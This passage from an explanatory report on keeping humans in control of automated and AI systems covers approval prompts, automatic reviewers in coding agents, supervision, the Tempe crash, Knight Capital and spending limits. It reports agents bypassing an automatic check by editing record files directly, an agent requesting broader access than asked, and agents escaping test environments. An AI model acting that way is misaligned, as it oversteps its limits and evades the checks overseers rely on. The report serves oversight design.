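| The details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
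| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be chance, because each group had only 20 people. With each of the two fuller prompts, reviewers still approved 7 of 30 of the hardest cases, where the problem ran through several intermediate files.

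Another way to inform the reviewer is to try the action first. Wu and colleagues built a system that saves the state of the workspace, runs the command in isolation and records which files changed and which connections it attempted. An approver reads this record, and if they reject the command, the system restores the saved state. Their approver was an AI model, but a person could read the same record. On one set of tasks, 6.7% ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% under six existing systems. The method doesn't work for a bank transfer, because restoring the company's files doesn't bring the money back.

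### Choosing the gates

The fuller prompts took about twice as long to answer as the short description, so an organisation can use them only if it asks less often. It can start by allowing reversible actions without approval. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a service for scientific computing, the agent reads freely and edits files in the user's project folders without asking. It needs approval to write anywhere else or to submit a computing job. Writing elsewhere is risky because the agent could alter the settings that define its own permissions.

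This saves the reviewer's attention for actions that matter, but somebody has to sort the actions correctly. Claude Code's automatic check skipped edits to files inside the project, on the reasoning that programmers can review and restore them. In the test by Ji and colleagues, some of those files recorded which stored items existed, and an agent that couldn't find the usual deletion tool edited the records directly. More than a third of all actions that changed something bypassed the check this way. The sorting should therefore depend on what an action does, whichever tool the agent uses.

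Approving a whole plan replaces dozens of small questions with one that people seem to take seriously. It also lets them stop a wrong approach before the agent starts. But the agent may not follow the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described. A company that relies on plans therefore needs to require further approval for any departure from them. It may also need to require approval partway through a long task. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming at the end.

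In batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together, which makes a harmful combination easier to notice. A clerk who reviews the afternoon's 40 payments in one sitting may spot that three go to the same new account, which would be hard to notice from prompts spread over four hours. Batch review suits drafts and unreleased software, but it suits payments only if the system holds the money until the review is over.

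For rare and important decisions, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the system's. This protects them from anchoring, the tendency of a suggestion to influence later judgement. An official deciding on a disability claim would read the file and write down "grant" or "refuse" before opening the system's proposal. If the two answers differed, the claim would be marked for a second look, and over time the record would show whether the official ever disagrees with the system. Reviewing this way takes nearly as long as deciding without the system, so it makes no sense for 25,000 prompts a year.

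Some actions should be banned without asking a person, because nobody should approve them. A ban works as well at the five-hundredth request as at the first. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. Yet people rarely choose a ban when software lets them set one. Yan asked a group of 35 participants to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "never" for only 16.

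The "never" rules stopped all 31 overreaching actions they covered. The "ask" rules sent 199 such actions back to the participants, who approved two-thirds of them. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who had to approve every action. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. An organisation may do better to write the bans itself and accept that staff will sometimes have to carry out a legitimate but banned action by hand.

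### The control that remains

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began using auto mode as the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. New users of the competing coding tool Cursor also start with an automatic reviewer, according to Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and users are interrupted in only about 7% of conversations.

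In Claude Code, the reviewer is a second AI model. As Anthropic described the design, this model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. OpenAI says it separates the two jobs because an agent built to finish a task is under pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. When Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval.

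A user who never sees a request has neither the information nor the time to change its outcome, and so no longer controls the actions that the automatic check approves, except by interrupting the agent while it runs. People still decide which files and services the agent can reach, which destinations count as trusted, which actions need a person's approval and which are forbidden. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the automatic reviewer leaves the agent's file and network limits in place and changes only who answers a request to go beyond them.

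These limits differ in strength. In Claude Code, an administrator's outright ban applies before the automatic check, and nobody can override it. A softer block only guides the check, and Anthropic warns that an individual developer can override such a block by adding an exception. A company that confuses the two may believe it has banned something that its staff can still permit. Somebody also has to answer for the check's mistakes, and that person needs to know how often they happen in the company's own work.

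Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. For the invoices, an automatic check could approve payments to familiar accounts and leave payments to changed accounts for the clerk to review. The clerk would need more time than the few seconds per decision that some reviewers of insurance claims and military targets have had.

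## Supervising a system that acts on its own

An organisation that cannot hold up every action for approval can instead put a person "on the loop", to watch the system and intervene when necessary. The overseer then gets no prompt when a decision is due. A clerk who supervises the five o'clock payment run, for example, has to spot the bad payment among the good ones and act without being asked.

The clerk watches signals, such as the amounts and the age of each bank account, and must complete the four steps of the time test: noticing a deviation, understanding it, deciding and acting. A clerk can fail at any step. For example, one who notices a new account but doesn't know why it matters may still be trying to find out when the money leaves.

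The knowledge this requires is called "situation awareness", a term from military aviation. The standard definition, by the American engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. The clerk reaches the first level by seeing the new account, the second by realising that it could mean fraud, and the third by knowing that the money will go at five and that the bank cannot recall it. People who do a job by hand build up this knowledge as they work, but someone who has only been watching may have to assemble it while taking over. This is why Gaube and colleagues make situation awareness a requirement for a safe handover.

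### Why attention fades

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals during long watches. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps, and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

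Reliable machines add a second problem, automation complacency, in which people monitor a system too little because it rarely fails. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, cites evidence of complacency from air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect failures less well in systems that seldom fail, so making software more reliable can make its overseer worse at noticing when it fails.

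### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 a Volvo carrying Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel, with instructions to watch the road, keep her hands and foot hovering over the controls, and take over in an emergency. NTSB investigators reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator:

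| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other" again and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
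| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles (63 kilometres) an hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected the pedestrian early but never correctly predicted where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

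Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then braking couldn't prevent it, so the software planned to slow down gently. The design relied on the operator to deal with the emergency but didn't warn her when it began.

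The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start a response that prevented the crash. So supervision could have worked in the time available, but only if the operator was already watching. Earlier on the same trip, she took the wheel three seconds after the software warned that it was disengaging. The alert before the crash left her one-fifteenth of that time.

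Uber's setup also switched off the Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for which command to follow if the systems conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its own system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

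About five months before the crash, Uber also stopped putting a second employee in each car. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and a new tablet made that task simple enough for the driver to do. But a colleague in the passenger seat could have seen the pedestrian or objected to the driver watching a television show. Supervisors could have noticed some distracted operators by reviewing recordings from the cameras facing them, but they rarely did.

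The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The operator had already completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber checked its operators infrequently but still caught 18 breaking its phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018. This suggests a problem with the job as well as with one employee, even if choosing to watch television is different from losing concentration on a dull task. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in the car and left Volvo's braking system on.

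### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, while the operator who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

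After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide but brought no criminal charges against Uber. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

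Elish's term only partly fits this case. The operator could have stopped the car, and she broke a rule she knew. But she had no say in the decisions that made her the last protection against a known weakness in the software. An organisation that punishes an inattentive overseer still has to explain why one person's lapse was enough to kill someone.

### How many systems one person can supervise

Removing the second employee let Uber run more cars with the same staff. Other companies go further and assign several machines to each person. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a formula for the limit. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. One person can then keep this many robots working:

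**number of systems = neglect time / interaction time + 1**

If each robot works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, one person can supervise 10 / 2 + 1 = 6 robots. Helping all six in turn takes 12 minutes, and by then the first needs help again.

This works only if the robots take turns needing help. Suppose instead that both times vary at random around the same averages, as in a standard queueing model with exponential times. With six robots, each call for help then waits nearly three minutes on average, and about four robots are working at any moment instead of five. With four robots, the average wait falls to about 1.3 minutes. If a fault affects all six robots at once, the last one waits ten minutes. A company may accept these waits if they only waste time, but if harm can occur during a wait, it should have enough staff for the times when many robots need help at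 once.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing that as a command. They think the second step, regaining situation awareness, probably limits how many robots a person can handle the most. Much of the interaction effort is mental, so it is hard to time directly. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure how many robots people can operate and use the equation to calculate the effort.

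The formula's more serious limitation for safety is that it describes how many machines a person can keep productive, which is a poor guide to how many errors the person will catch. Olsen and Goodrich mention a robot that appears to need no help because it is moving quickly towards its target, but is about to enter a dead end.

### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Some driverless taxi companies have only one person on duty for about every 40 vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one person for about 43 vehicles. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports that the Chinese company WeRide has 40 vehicles per operator, up from 10 a year earlier, and that Pony.ai has 20. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide had three vehicles per operator.

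These Waymo assistants do a different job from the operator in Tempe, because they do not continuously watch any vehicle. The driving software sends them a question when its confidence is low, and it can accept or reject their answer. So nobody is on the loop for a hazard that the software fails to recognise, and a remote assistant would not have helped a pedestrian whom the software had mislabelled.

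The published figures put an upper limit on how much help the cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply about 706,000 minutes a week, and Waymo provides over 400,000 rides in that time, which leaves less than 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride. The actual time spent helping could be far lower, since assistants may spend much of a shift waiting. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven companies in 2026, says that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether a ratio of 43 reflects very capable cars or overstretched people.

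The formula is weak when many cars request help at once, and this has already caused trouble on the road. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left groups of Waymo's cars stopped at intersections. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that, according to Waymo, the blackout caused a spike in requests that overwhelmed its remote assistance. Staffing for an average day does not protect against an event in which hundreds of cars need help at the same time.

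Remote assistants can also be wrong. Markey's report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus displaying its stop sign, although the companies told his office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### People who watch software agents

Programmers who use AI agents have increasingly chosen to supervise them instead of approving each action. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

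Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently, and perhaps better, by watching the work as a whole and intervening when it goes wrong instead of checking each small step. The reasons for interruptions give this some support, since the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, even as the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

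The same figures are compatible with less supervision. A user who approves each action can object by refusing it, and has little need to interrupt. Once that user switches approvals off, interrupting is the main way to object, so the rate of interruptions could rise while the total number of objections falls. Some interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In the study, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The study did not measure whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns that experienced users did not interrupt, or how many mistakes they missed.

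Anthropic acknowledges several other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users got approval prompts by default, so part of the change may come from people adjusting their settings. Software is also easier to supervise than most work because people can test it before they release it. The data show that people supervise differently as they gain experience, but to find out whether they catch more errors, someone would have to plant errors and count how many they catch.

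Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight. Developers set limits before the agent starts, plan the work with it, monitor it as it runs and review the result. A developer who approves everything automatically may therefore be overseeing the agent before or after the run, which a count of interruptions would miss.

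Developers also take shortcuts. Agent-written code is difficult to review, and some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Tests detect only the faults they cover, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on agents' repairs that passed the tests but didn't work. They conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight, which is reasonable for a prototype but risky for a hospital's records. Twelve of the 17 developers in the study worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and all 17 used agents regularly, so the study can't show how common the shortcuts are. The researchers expect people with less experience to find oversight harder.

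### Alarms, questions and handovers

If people can't watch everything, the system has to direct their attention. Olsen and Goodrich compare three ways of doing this. The simplest shows each robot in turn, like a security monitor that cycles through the cameras, but an intruder can get past while the guard is looking at another picture. The second shows all the robots at once and lets the person choose, which takes longer as the number of robots grows. The third ranks the robots by how urgently they need attention, which saves the most effort if the ranking is good. A ranking based on movement would work badly for the guard on a windy night, because moving trees would fill the screen.

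Alarms in the payment run should therefore be ranked by the likely harm and the time left to prevent it. A €40,000 payment to a new account that leaves in ten minutes should rank above a €90 payment with a missing order number, even if the software is more certain that the second is irregular. Warnings with the same cause should appear as one alarm. Forty separate warnings about one faulty software update would overwhelm the clerk just when the whole run should be stopped.

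The system can also stop and ask when it is unsure, so that a person decides those cases. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. These pauses reduce the need for constant watching, but Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments. An agent that is confidently wrong will not ask, so the overseer still needs a way to check work the agent did not ask about.

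When the system hands over control, it has to alert the person early enough for them to regain situation awareness and act. Uber's software did this when the car approached the edge of its mapped area. It sounded an early alert for the operator to take control, and if she didn't, it sounded a second alert and began to slow the car. In the emergency, however, it gave her only a fifth of a second to respond.

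An alert's content matters as well as its timing. If an alert reads only "Payment anomaly", the clerk has to find out everything else. A better alert would follow Endsley's levels: this supplier's account changed yesterday, nobody has confirmed the change by telephone, and €40,000 will go out at five. It should also state what the system will do if nobody responds, because the safest default depends on the job. A doubtful payment can usually stay in the queue overnight. Several of the taxi companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they lose contact with remote staff, but a car that stops in the middle of an intersection creates a new hazard.

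## Setting limits and stops when no person can react in time

No clerk can supervise an invoice system that sends hundreds of payments a second. People can still control a system that fast, but they have to decide beforehand what it may do, how much of it, for how long, and what will make it stop.

For the invoice system, the finance director might set these limits:

| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
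|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The system can pay approved suppliers but cannot add one or change a bank account | It pays an approved supplier twice |
| Spending cap | At most €50,000 an hour | It makes many small wrong payments |
| Rate cap | At most 20 payments a minute | It makes one very large wrong payment |
| Place and duration | One bank account, working hours only, with a permission that expires each month | It makes a mistake during working hours |
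| Automatic halt | Payments stop if the system pays the same invoice twice | A fault produces some other pattern |
| Stop command | Any clerk can freeze the queue | The money has already left |
| Undo | The bank can recall a payment for an hour | The fraud comes to light the next day |

No single limit covers every case, so a company usually needs several. Some weapons have limits on both area and duration for the same reason, and some insulin pumps stop delivery when blood sugar falls too low.

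Narrow permissions are the simplest of these limits because they work even when nothing recognises that an action is wrong. Anthropic describes a case in which one of its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control. The company's automatic check detected the mismatch. If Claude's account had been unable to grant that role, the request would have failed even without the check.

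Financial markets have the longest experience with the other limits, since computers there have traded faster than people can follow for decades.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The collapse began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A trader wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts to protect against a fall in share prices. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

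The 9% rule works as a cap on the rate of selling only when the market is calm. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next, but if volume jumps to 100,000, it sells 9,000. The rule depends on heavy trading being a sign that there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. This raised the volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep them.

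According to the official report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010), the program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45. In the last four and a half minutes of that period, the price fell by more than 5%. At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers showed more interest and prices stabilised. The timing makes it likely that the pause ended the fall, though one event can't prove it. Five seconds would have been too short for a person to work out what was happening and decide to halt the market.

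The pause covered only the futures. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), counted more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, which helped many investors, but they had to set a cutoff, so someone who had sold at 65% below the earlier price got the shares back, while someone who had sold at 55% below did not.

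### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost control of its software.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which had a counter to stop it once it had traded enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg would still stop.

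In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran the old function without a working counter. In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. It lost over $460 million.

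Staff at Knight had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position growing in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

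Knight also had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to find the fault while the router kept trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those too. However, another part of the firm already had a system that automatically shut down certain trading strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

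### What a cap would have saved

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. If someone had taken five minutes to notice, understand, decide and disconnect the router, the firm would have lost about $50 million. A $5 million cap on losses would have halted trading after about 30 seconds.

A halt takes a moment to work, so the cap alone understates the loss:

**largest loss = cap + loss per minute × minutes the halt takes**

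If the halt took another five seconds, Knight would have lost a little under $1 million more. With a human response, no cap limits the loss, which depends entirely on how quickly the person acts.

The $10 million a minute is an average. The failed repair made matters worse partway through, and Knight knew its full loss only after it had disposed of the shares. Position size is easier to limit than losses, because software can count a position as it grows. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the account's existing $2 million limit in under a second.

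The SEC also mentions comparing the orders leaving the router with those that entered it, a check that requires no monetary limit. A router that has received an order for 1,000 shares and is about to buy its 2,000th share has plainly gone wrong. The invoice system could use the same check by comparing the total paid to each supplier with the total on that supplier's invoices.

### The rules for trading

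A rule against this kind of accident was already in force when Knight failed. The SEC had adopted the market access rule, 15c3-5, in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. It requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, are duplicates, or have an implausible price or size. Brokers must also review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC (2013) called the Knight case its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

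Price bands protect the market from a broker whose own controls fail. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the US "limit up/limit down" plan, which sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either side, so a share that averaged $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the highest offer to buy reaches the top of the band, or the lowest offer to sell reaches the bottom, trading in the share stops for five minutes unless traders fill or withdraw that offer within 15 seconds.

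In 2025, shares reached that 15-second stage 97,195 times, and only 10,763 of these cases led to the longer pause. In the rest, trading returned to normal without it.

European rules also require trading firms to have a kill function that can cancel all their unfilled orders at once in an emergency. A kill function would have limited the damage at Knight, but it would not have reversed completed trades. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) adds that a firm using someone else's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. ESMA also says that the rules still apply when a trader approves each order, if software chose the price, timing or quantity.

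The law firm Macfarlanes writes in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* that ESMA expects firms to use hard blocks, which stop an order automatically, and soft blocks, which only warn the trader. The trader in charge and an independent risk team should also each monitor the firm's algorithms in real time.

### What regulators have said about AI

ESMA's non-binding briefing also covers AI. As Macfarlanes explains, firms setting their limits should consider whether a trading signal comes from a technology that can give different answers to the same input, and the risks of methods such as neural networks and generative AI. ESMA also suggests retesting an algorithm after retraining its machine-learning parts, and warns that small adjustments can add up to a major untested change. The EU's AI Act does not currently treat AI used in trading as high-risk.

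In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, has addressed AI agents more directly. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* reports that it warned that agents may act without human sign-off, exceed their intended authority or be hard to audit. It wants brokers to make sure they still follow existing rules on supervision and record-keeping when they use AI. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that in January 2026 the regulator described how firms were starting to use agents and invited them to explain their approach. FINRA was still gathering information about agents at that point, but the older rules already cover any order that reaches the market, whether it comes from a person, a simple program or an AI agent.

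### How limits fail

The Flash Crash showed that a limit can be too loose to take effect. US exchanges already had circuit breakers that would halt the whole market, the first after a 10% fall, but Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes that none was triggered that day. Regulators later lowered that first threshold to 7%, and in March 2020 the market halted four times, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

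A moving limit can allow a large loss if it happens gradually. The price bands follow the average of the last five minutes, so a share that falls by half a percent every minute could lose about a quarter of its value in an hour without reaching a 5% band. That may be right for a market, where a steady fall can reflect bad news. But a payment system with an hourly cap also needs a monthly one, or small losses could continue indefinitely.

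People also tend to raise limits over time. Suppose the invoice system has a cap of €50,000 an hour and stops at the end of March because several large but genuine bills arrive together. If the finance director doubles the cap then, and again in June and September for the same reason, it reaches €400,000, and a fault can do eight times as much damage in an hour. Each decision was reasonable, since the cap had delayed honest suppliers and prevented no fraud. But a temporary increase that expired at midnight would have solved the problem without permanently raising the cap. ESMA expects the trading, risk and compliance departments all to take part in setting hard blocks, which makes it harder for the people a limit slows down to raise it on their own.

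Programmers also loosen limits. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code users with standing permissions for typed commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside any permission broad enough to let the agent run any code.

A limit that nobody has tested may not work. Power Peg's counter was a limit, and Knight accidentally disabled it seven years before it was needed. In its reviews, Knight mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of its desks had accidentally used test data to trade in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not broadly consider whether others could also send wrong orders. To test the invoice system's cap, somebody has to try to exceed it, preferably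 with fake payments on a copy of the system. ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting whenever they change a threshold or the logic of their kill switch.

A stop can itself do harm, particularly if it covers only part of a system. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes investigators' early hypothesis that the New York Stock Exchange made the disruption of the Flash Crash worse by slowing its own trading while other exchanges had no such mechanism. On 24 August 2015, E-Mini futures hit a limit of 5% below their previous close and paused for five minutes. SEC staff (2015) recorded that a fund tracking the same index then opened 5.2% down and fell to 7.8% down within five minutes. The fund might have fallen anyway, but the pause evidently didn't calm investors. According to Dan Barnes in *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*, the Bank of England found that pauses may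 even have amplified a sudden fall in the pound in October 2016.

An organisation therefore has to work out what a halt would do before choosing it. Freezing supplier payments overnight usually does little harm, but freezing the payroll on the last day of the month could leave employees unable to pay their rent. A safer payroll halt would block new payees and changed amounts but still let regular wages go out.

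### Keeping the limit outside the model

A bank can enforce a €5,000 spending limit on a company's AI agent by refusing any payment from the agent's account that exceeds it. The limit then holds even if the model loses count, misreads the rule or follows a contrary instruction hidden in a supplier's note. It also holds for kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought of. If the company only tells the agent not to spend more than €5,000, any of these errors can lead it to overspend, because the instruction is just part of the text the model works from, along with the invoices.

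The limit should be as close as possible to the action it restricts. Knight's controls checked orders before they reached the router, so they didn't catch the excess orders that the router created. The limit should also apply to the total, because ten agents with a cap of €5,000 each can spend €50,000 between them. Knight had limits for some trading groups but no automatic one for the whole firm. The agent must not have the password that changes the cap. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems, so the outer limits need testing against an agent that looks for ways around them.

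In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and completing the task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the models must accept being shut down, and must let a task fail if they can finish it only by getting around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

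Training a model to accept shutdown is worthwhile because a cooperative model can stop cleanly and report what it left unfinished. But the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If that happened, the training would have failed, and people would have to cut off the model's accounts, network access or computing power.

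According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, Microsoft's chief executive said in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. He also said an authorised person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task. Companies guard against an accountant's mistakes or dishonesty in a similar way, by setting signing limits, requiring a second signature for large sums and keeping the ability to cancel the accountant's access.

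Stopping in the middle of a task takes some preparation. If a clerk freezes the invoice system after it has paid 40 of 100 suppliers, the payments waiting at the bank and any other agents the system has started have to stop too. Someone also needs a reliable record of which 40 were paid, or the restarted system may pay them twice. And the clerk needs permission to use the stop without first proving that something is wrong, since a false alarm that delays payments for an hour usually does far less harm than waiting for proof.

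### Whether control by rule is human control

A cap allows or blocks each payment without anyone judging it, so no person controls the individual payment. The finance director controls the range of possible outcomes, which Baum and Laux would count as being on the loop, even if the director is asleep when the cap takes effect.

This can reasonably be called human control. The finance director can study last year's payments, ask the suppliers and take a week to decide. Knight's technicians had to decide while losing $10 million a minute, and one of their decisions increased the loss. For fast systems, a decision made calmly beforehand may reflect what people want better than one made within seconds during an emergency.

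But a cap can only act on what software can measure. A €90 payment to a fraudster is below every limit in the table. An AI system can also wrongly refuse a disability claim without breaching any limit on spending, messages or operating hours. Limits work well against harm that adds up, such as money lost or files deleted, but poorly against a decision that wrongs one person. Decisions of that kind still need someone to consider the case, even if the system could make thousands of them in a second.

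Control by rule can also leave nobody feeling responsible. In *Responsibility, Habit, and Control* (2026), Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic divides responsibility for autonomous systems between the people who design them, the people who operate them and the institutions that oversee them. The system itself has a task but no moral responsibility. She warns that when several systems control one another, the people involved may feel less accountable. The market access rule is meant to prevent this by requiring the chief executive to certify the controls. Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, and didn't notice that it stopped short of saying the firm complied. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements.

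Signing off on limits is a better check if the person who signs regularly sees what the limits have done. The committee that runs the US price bands publishes yearly figures on how often the bands stop trading, for which kinds of share and at what time of day, and considers whether to change the bands. For 2025 it decided to leave them as they were, but it found a gap in their hours. They apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., and exchanges planned to start overnight trading in December 2026, so in May the committee was preparing to propose overnight bands. The finance director could similarly review a monthly page that lists every halt, every payment that came close to a cap and every change to a limit, with the name of the person who made it.

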